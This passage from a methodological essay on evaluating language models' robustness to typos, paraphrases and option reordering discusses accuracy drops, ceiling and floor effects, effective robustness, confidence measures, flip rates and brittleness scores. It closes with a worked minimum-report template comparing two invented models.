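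The remaining correlation depends on the scale. Dividing each drop by the accuracy above 25% gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B each lost 21% of it, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 17%. Across the fifteen models that scored well above 25%, the correlation between size and this share is about −0.7, so larger models look more robust. On the log-odds scale, the larger Llama models look more fragile again. Models with higher clean scores lost more points, but these data don't settle whether larger models are more sensitive to synonyms.

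A floor can also hide damage when there is no guessing, because answers that are already wrong under exact match can get worse without affecting D. On SQuAD, the smallest model, gemma-3-270m-it, had an exact-match score of 20.8% and lost only 0.9 points to synonyms, the smallest such drop in the study. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partly right answers, fell by 2.6 points. For most of the larger models, exact match fell further than F1.

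### Room for an intervention to work

A researcher can show that a treatment makes a model more robust only if the untreated model has a large enough drop to reduce. If the untreated D is 0.5 points, even a perfect treatment can reduce it by only 0.5 points. A treated D below zero would not be a further success, for the reasons given in the section on negative values.

In *Robustness of Prompting* (2025), the untreated model fell from 84.3% to 58.9%, a drop of 25.4 points, and the proposed prompting method reduced the drop to 10.3 points. When the initial drop is this large, a treatment can reduce it by enough to detect with few questions. If the treatment doesn't change clean accuracy, D changes by as much as perturbed accuracy does, so the sample-size formula from the section on chance applies. Detecting the change of 15.1 points takes about 80 questions if the treated and untreated models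 differ in correctness on 25% of them. If D were only one point, halving it would change perturbed accuracy by half a point, and detecting that would take about 15,700 questions even if the models differed in correctness on only 5% of them.

A failed test with a small untreated D therefore shows little about the treatment, which might be useless or might have had nothing to fix. An untreated D near zero can also result from many flips that cancel out, and the treatment might reduce those flips without changing D. The practical course is to measure the untreated model first and change the test if the model's drop is smaller than the effect the researcher hopes to find.

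The same problem arises at the floor. If the untreated model gets 5% of clean questions right, a treatment that removed the whole effect of the alteration could recover at most 5 points. So a weak model with a small D is a poor choice for testing a treatment, even if it takes little compute to run.

### Using harder questions

The most direct remedy for a ceiling is a harder test. In the margin model with s at 0.3, D is at least 10 points when clean accuracy is between about 33% and 77%, so mild damage is easiest to see on a test where clean accuracy falls in that range. The range should be higher for a multiple-choice test, to keep accuracy well above the level expected from guessing. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend larger tests and separate results for groups of questions, which can reveal a drop on hard questions that isn't visible in the overall score.

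However, harder questions may require different skills, so a drop on olympiad mathematics does not show that a model will misread a misspelled shopping question. If users will ask easy questions, the researcher still needs to test the model on easy questions, even if that takes a much larger sample.

Selecting the hard questions from an existing test also selects faulty ones. In the medical audit, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models agreed on the same alternative to the reference answer, and the auditors rejected the reference answer in 59. More than half of the apparently hardest questions therefore had doubtful reference answers. If questions are classed as hard because the tested model failed them in a single clean run, regression to the mean will also produce a false gain.

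Choosing questions that another model got wrong can distort comparisons too. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 performed near chance on these pictures, while accuracy rose steeply among better networks. Human difficulty ratings, fixed before any model answers, avoid this dependence on one model's errors.

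### Raising the strength of the alteration

A researcher can instead keep the same questions and make the alteration stronger until accuracy falls. *Robustness of Prompting* altered 1, 4 and 7 characters per question. *Brittlebench* increased the number of alterations for Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. More typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily, extra spaces and line breaks had little effect or an irregular one, and large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops.

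The result is a curve of accuracy against strength. Two models that both lose one point with a single typo may differ clearly with four typos. The researcher can also report the strength at which each model has lost, say, 10 points. In the margin model, accuracy falls 10 points from 98% when margins shrink by about 0.88, roughly three times the 0.3 that lowers it by only 2 points.

Stronger alterations are more likely to destroy the information needed to answer, so researchers have to repeat the validity checks at every strength. Stronger alterations are also less realistic. A model that fails at seven typos per question may still work well for users who rarely make more than one. The curve is most useful for comparing models or treatments, while the drop at a realistic strength better estimates what users will experience.

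### Comparing the drop with what is normal

Effective robustness, the measure used earlier to judge interventions, also corrects for the clean score. Let β(A) be the perturbed accuracy typical of models with clean accuracy A. Then

effective robustness = P − β(A)

Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the perturbed data, but it drops 14 points while the first drops 5. If models at 80% typically fall to 68%, and models at 90% typically fall to 80%, the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4.

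To estimate β, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* converted accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line through 78 standard classifiers. Clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on one new set of pictures. Kostić and colleagues' MMLU results allow a simpler comparison. Five models had clean scores between 80.0% and 81.4%. Four lost 9.3 to 9.6 points with synonym substitution, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 8.3, so its effective robustness is about +1 point relative to the other four.

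Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the method to more than 350 models and 16 question-answering datasets. They compared F1 scores on SQuAD with scores on questions from other sources, such as news articles and product reviews, so their results concern new questions rather than altered copies of existing ones. Models with fully retrained weights followed a common trend, including those trained with two methods meant to improve robustness. These methods could raise a model's score without making it more robust than expected from its accuracy.

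Models that answered without training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in the prompt, lay above that trend. A single baseline therefore does not suit every kind of model, and the choice of comparison group can change the result. Estimating β also requires many models. If the same alteration lowers all their scores, the baseline includes that drop, and a badly affected model can have an effective robustness of zero.

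High effective robustness can also accompany low accuracy. In the study of image classifiers, networks trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of neighbouring video frames. But on that set, the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without that training.

### Testing problems one at a time

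Every problem labelled in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* starts at 100%, so the labels avoid differences in baseline. Each label depends on the largest drop among seven kinds of rewrite. The labels can distinguish two models with the same high score, since one may solve its problems under every kind of rewrite and the other under only some.

The results also complicate the mastery argument. On 34 labelled cases from olympiad problems, a measure of difficulty rated a robust case as easier than a fragile one 88% of the time. On another collection, MATH, it did so only 35% of the time, so the harder problems tended to be more robust. Much of the reversal may come from one type of rewrite, which changed a problem's setting and was applied by the organisers more often to easy problems. When the researchers excluded problems with that rewrite, the olympiad pattern returned, but they chose this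 subset after seeing the reversal.

The kind of rewrite matters as much as the threshold. Olympiad problems were most often labeled fragile because of an added premise that contradicted the problem, so that the right response was to report that no solution exists. Such a rewrite is a useful test of whether a model checks its premises, but it changes the problem's meaning. A researcher interested in D should calculate the largest drop only over rewrites that preserve meaning.

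Labels based on the largest drop across rewrites also need many attempts per problem. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of solving a problem in any form, and a researcher tries each of seven rewrites four times. One failure in four attempts is a drop of 0.25, enough to label the problem fragile. The chance of at least one failure in 28 attempts is 43%, so nearly half of such problems would be labeled fragile even though the rewrites had no effect. With 40 attempts per rewrite, a problem would need ten failures on a single rewrite to be labeled fragile, which would almost never happen by chance.

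## What a difference in accuracy cannot show, and what to report beside it

Harder questions and stronger alterations can reveal a drop in accuracy that an easy test hides, but every answer still scores 1 or 0. That score doesn't show how confident the model was, how much computation it used, what kind of mistake it made, or whether another wording would have changed the result. Researchers can measure all of these, though each measure has its own weakness.

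### Confidence

When a model chooses among fixed options, researchers can often read the probability it gives to each one. The confidence margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 90%, which falls to 55% when the question contains a typo. The confidence margin shrinks from 80 points to 10, but the answer scores 1 both times and adds nothing to D.

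Two standard measures reflect the change, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the right answer, and here it rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and those of a perfect forecast, which gives the right answer a probability of 1. It rises from 0.02 to 0.405.

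*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* tested six models on 3,360 French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typos. In the mild version, which altered 2.5% to 5% of the words, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Its negative log-likelihood rose from 0.506 to 0.520, a change that remained significant after correction for 48 comparisons. The average probability of the right answer fell by 0.93 percentage points, about five times as much as accuracy.

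The confidence margin on the clean question also helps predict which right answers a model will lose. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* sorted each model's right answers into four equal groups by margin. The group with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the losses, depending on the model and the strength of the alteration. If many right answers on a test have small margins, a slightly stronger alteration could therefore make the model lose many more of them.

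Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, and the probability of an option letter is a poor measure of confidence in a long written answer. NLL also depends heavily on overconfidence. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same clean accuracy (78.7% and 78.4%), but Gemma's NLL was 0.873 and Qwen's was 0.571. Rescaling Gemma's probabilities with a single number, fitted on separate clean questions, cut its NLL on the strongly altered questions from 0.897 to 0.605 without changing any answer. NLL is therefore better for comparing one model's results on clean and altered questions than for comparing different models, and any rescaling has to be the same for both sets of questions.

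Lower confidence on a misspelled question is reasonable if the model's confidence still matches its success rate, which researchers can check. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 40% and 50%, it was right 51% of the time on clean questions but 34% on strongly altered ones, although its average confidence in that band was about 46% in both cases. Its overall calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, hardly changed (6.5 points against 6.0). That band is a small part of the data, but the mismatch would matter to someone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to check.

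### Cost

A model can also reach the same answer with more work. *AgentPerturb* measured this for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. On disturbed tasks, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The second figure includes the tokens used in failed runs, so it more closely reflects what a user pays per finished task.

The median successful run cost about the same as before, so a few very expensive runs account for the increase. A typical user would not notice it, but someone paying for thousands of runs would. Successful runs cost the most when the tool descriptions were incorrect, because the model kept guessing how to call the tool.

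The 73% is a rough figure. With 25 clean tasks per benchmark and clean scores of 64% and 16%, Hunyuan-3-High had at most 20 successful clean runs, compared with nearly 190 successful disturbed runs. Twenty runs could easily include no runaway case by chance. Some of the disturbances also removed or falsified information, so the figure does not estimate how a typo affects token use. To estimate that, a researcher should compare tokens on tasks the model solved in both versions, and report the median as well as the mean.

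### Changes among wrong answers

Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect D or the counts of losses and gains. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, strong alterations changed 11.5% of Gemma-3-4B's answers. Losses accounted for 5.3 percentage points, gains for 4.0, and changes between two wrong answers for 2.3.

Such changes can matter more than the drop in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues also counted refusals on SimpleQA. Paraphrasing barely changed Qwen-3 4B's accuracy there (1.7% to 1.6%), but its wrong answers fell from 49.9% to 42.5% and its refusals rose by about the same amount. LLaMA-3 8B lost 0.4 points of accuracy, whereas its wrong answers rose by 2.9 points. Both models' accuracy was so close to zero that D could not have shown much, so only the wrong answers and refusals are informative here.

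Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they do. If the right dose of a drug is 5 mg, a model might answer 4 mg to the clean question and 50 mg to the perturbed one. Both answers score 0 under exact match. A researcher can capture the difference by sorting answers into categories such as right, declined, minor error and dangerous error, and counting how many change category after perturbation. Researchers need to define the categories before anyone sees the results, and people will disagree about some cases.

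Some studies combine severity with other measures in a single score. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested models on damaged pictures from chemistry and mathematics questions. Their index averages four terms: the relative drop, the change in calibration error, the loss of variety in the model's answers, and a severity term that weights each new failure by type. The types describe causes, such as misread text or faulty spatial reasoning, not harm to a user. The severity term covers only questions the model answered correctly with the clean picture, so it would miss the change from 4 mg to 50 mg.

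If a model gives no confidence figures, Rehman and Shafique average the other three terms. This can change the index for the same behaviour, although they say it neither helps nor hurts the model. For example, if those three terms are each 0.20 and the calibration term would have been 0.04, the index is 0.20 instead of 0.16. They found that other weightings gave very similar results (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), so the choice of weights may matter less than whether the calibration term is included.

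Reading the wrong answers can also show why accuracy fell. When *Brittlebench* split or misspelled words in HumanEval's programming problems, scores collapsed almost completely because models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number". The logic was often sound, and a user could fix the output with a spelling check. Errors that nobody notices are worse, and *AgentPerturb* found that models can miss them too. It examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after solving the clean version, and the model rarely questioned the altered information before acting on it.

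### Right under every wording

Worst-case accuracy counts only the questions a model answers correctly in every version tried, while any-version accuracy counts those it answers correctly in at least one. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between them the reliability gap.

GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on GSM8K in the original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording, was 70.0%, so it failed at least one rewording of about a quarter of the questions it got right in the original. Each question had about nine wordings. If the errors had been independent, the model would have answered fewer than 40% of questions correctly in all of them, so the errors clustered in certain questions.

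Worst-case accuracy is very sensitive to faulty paraphrases, because a single one can make a question count as failed. Human checkers disputed 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases. If all of those were faulty and spread at random, nearly half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase among their eight or so. Even with the stricter filter, where checkers disputed about 2.3%, around 15% of questions would be affected. Most of the disputed paraphrases probably still had the same answer, but the 24-point gap is weaker evidence of fragility than it first appears.

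Chance also lowers worst-case accuracy. A useful control is to run the original wording as many times as there are versions and measure the share of questions that the model gets right every time. The difference between that share and worst-case accuracy is the part due to rewording.

Worst-case accuracy falls as the number of versions grows, so comparing studies of different sizes requires a correction. If a model is right on r of n versions of a question, the chance that m versions drawn at random are all right is

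(r / n) × ((r − 1) / (n − 1)) × … × ((r − m + 1) / (n − m + 1))

If a model answers 8 of a question's 9 paraphrases correctly, the chance that it answers m = 3 different paraphrases, drawn at random from the 9, all correctly is 67%. Averaging this chance over all questions makes results from a study with nine paraphrases per question comparable to those from a study with five, provided that the paraphrases were written in similar ways.

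Any-version accuracy has the opposite bias. Faghih and colleagues found that it was sometimes about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording, and they interpret the gap as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. That is plausible for open questions, but on a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that only guesses will get at least one of ten versions right 94% of the time.

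### Consistency and flip rates

Consistency is the share of questions for which a model gives the same answer to every version. Measuring it requires no reference answers, but a model can score high by repeating the same wrong answer.

Park and Lee (2026) show in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that an attempt to improve stability can produce more of these stable errors. They tested 41 models on 12 multiple-choice tests, asking each question several times with the options rotated so that every option appeared once at each letter. One remedy multiplies the model's probabilities for each option under two opposite orders and picks the option with the highest product. On tests with at least three options, it made answers change much less often and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions that got the same wrong answer every time. In about nine out of ten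 of these new cases, the model had already favoured that wrong option.

Their flip rate counts any question on which the chosen option changes, including from one wrong option to another. Accuracy limits how high it can go. With N questions and K orders, a model whose average accuracy is A gives N × K × (1 − A) wrong answers. Every question whose answer changes must include at least one of them, so

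flip rate ≤ K × (1 − A)

With four options, the flip rate cannot exceed 20% at 95% accuracy or 4% at 99%. A very accurate model will therefore have a low flip rate even if it has no special resistance to reordering. Across all the models and tests, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, and the relationship also held where this limit had no effect. Flip rates are therefore most informative for comparing models of similar accuracy.

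High consistency can also mean that a model ignores changes that should alter its answer. Contrast sets test for this with small edits that change the right answer, and count a set as correct only if the model gets every question in it right. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) found that Flan-T5-11B scored much lower on this measure than on the original questions alone. Part of that gap arises because several answers have to be right at once. Still, a model that gave the same answer to every question in a set would fail that set but get a perfect ordinary consistency score.

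A simple way to avoid rewarding stable errors is to report three shares of questions instead of one: those answered correctly in every version, those given the same wrong answer in every version, and the rest.

### Question difficulty and prompt sensitivity

*Brittlebench* separates two reasons why a model's results vary. Some questions are harder than others, and some questions go right or wrong depending on the version. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

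variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The first term on the right measures difficulty. It is the variance of the questions' average scores. The second measures prompt sensitivity. For a question with an average score of p, the variance within it is p(1 − p). Here is a small example:

| Question | Clean | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within |
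| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |

D is zero for all three alterations. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average variance within questions is 0.125, so the versions account for half of the total. *Brittlebench* calls this share the brittleness score. The score was around 50% for most of the open-weight models and over 25% for the commercial ones.

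The brittleness score can mislead because it is a share of the total variance, which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. If a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half of the versions, its brittleness score is about 51%. Another model always gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and gets the last 20 right in half of the versions. Its score is about 24%, although ten times as many of its questions depend on the version. Reporting both the share and the variance within questions (0.005 and 0.05 in these cases) avoids the problem.

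*Brittlebench*'s published scores are upper limits, because the variance within questions includes random differences between runs when each version is run only once. If every version is run twice, the random part can be estimated as half the share of cases in which the two runs disagree. If they disagree in 4% of cases, roughly 0.02 of the 0.125 is random.

### Perturbations that nobody tried

All these measures describe only the versions tested, so a small D for typos doesn't rule out a large drop from paraphrases. *Brittlebench* also found that pairs of perturbations lowered accuracy far more than single ones did.

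Gupta and colleagues give an older example of how uneven a model's abilities can be. They trained 19 models to recognise duplicate questions, and all scored above 89% on the standard test. They then tested the models on 53 sets of simple examples, each covering one skill, such as coping with typos, synonyms or negation. Each model exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the sets. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date, but passing one set was poor evidence that a model would pass the others.

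A small D does not show that a model can withstand someone searching for failures on purpose. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 makes a model give a harmful answer. A test with 1,000 random wordings has about a 90% chance of missing every such wording, and the expected effect on D is negligible. An attacker who can try 50,000 wordings has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Random sampling can estimate how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but ruling out deliberate attacks takes a search at least as thorough as the attacker's. Surviving a weak search proves little. Gupta and colleagues found that common attack programs, which edit a text until the model's answer changes, were easy to block.

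### A minimum report

Consider the claim "accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, so the model is robust". If the clean accuracy was 80.0% on 1,000 questions, the model could have had 5 losses and no gains, or 205 losses and 200 gains, or anything in between. Here is a minimum report for two invented models that both fit the claim:

| What to report | Model G | Model H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean and perturbed accuracy | 80.0% and 79.5% | 80.0% and 79.5% |
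| Losses (b) and gains (c) | 7 and 2 | 55 and 50 |
| 95% interval for D | −0.1 to 1.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| Control: flips between two clean runs | 5 | 25 |
| Validity check | 12 of 1,012 pairs removed before scoring | 12 of 1,012 pairs removed before scoring |
| Scorer | Official SQuAD script; D is 0.4 with a fixed model grader | Official SQuAD script; D is 0.6 with a fixed model grader |
| Aggregation rule | One typo version, chosen in advance | One typo version, chosen in advance |
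| Per-question measure: right in the clean version and five typo versions | 78.6% | 61.2% |

The last row can instead hold tokens per success for an agent, counts of dangerous errors for medical advice, or the confidence margin for a test where few answers change. With enough runs per question, instability and worst-tail degradation are even better choices. Other scales for D don't need an extra row.

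The claim does not hold for model H. The true drop could be as large as 2.5 points, and 105 outcomes changed, compared with about 25 that would have changed anyway. The model answered all six versions correctly for fewer than two thirds of the questions. A user who makes a typo has a fair chance of getting a different result, even though average accuracy is almost the same.

Model G's figures support a narrower statement: "On this test, typos of this kind lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.1, and changed only a few more answers than a rerun would." A report that calls the model "robust" would still need to state the kind and strength of the typos alongside that word.
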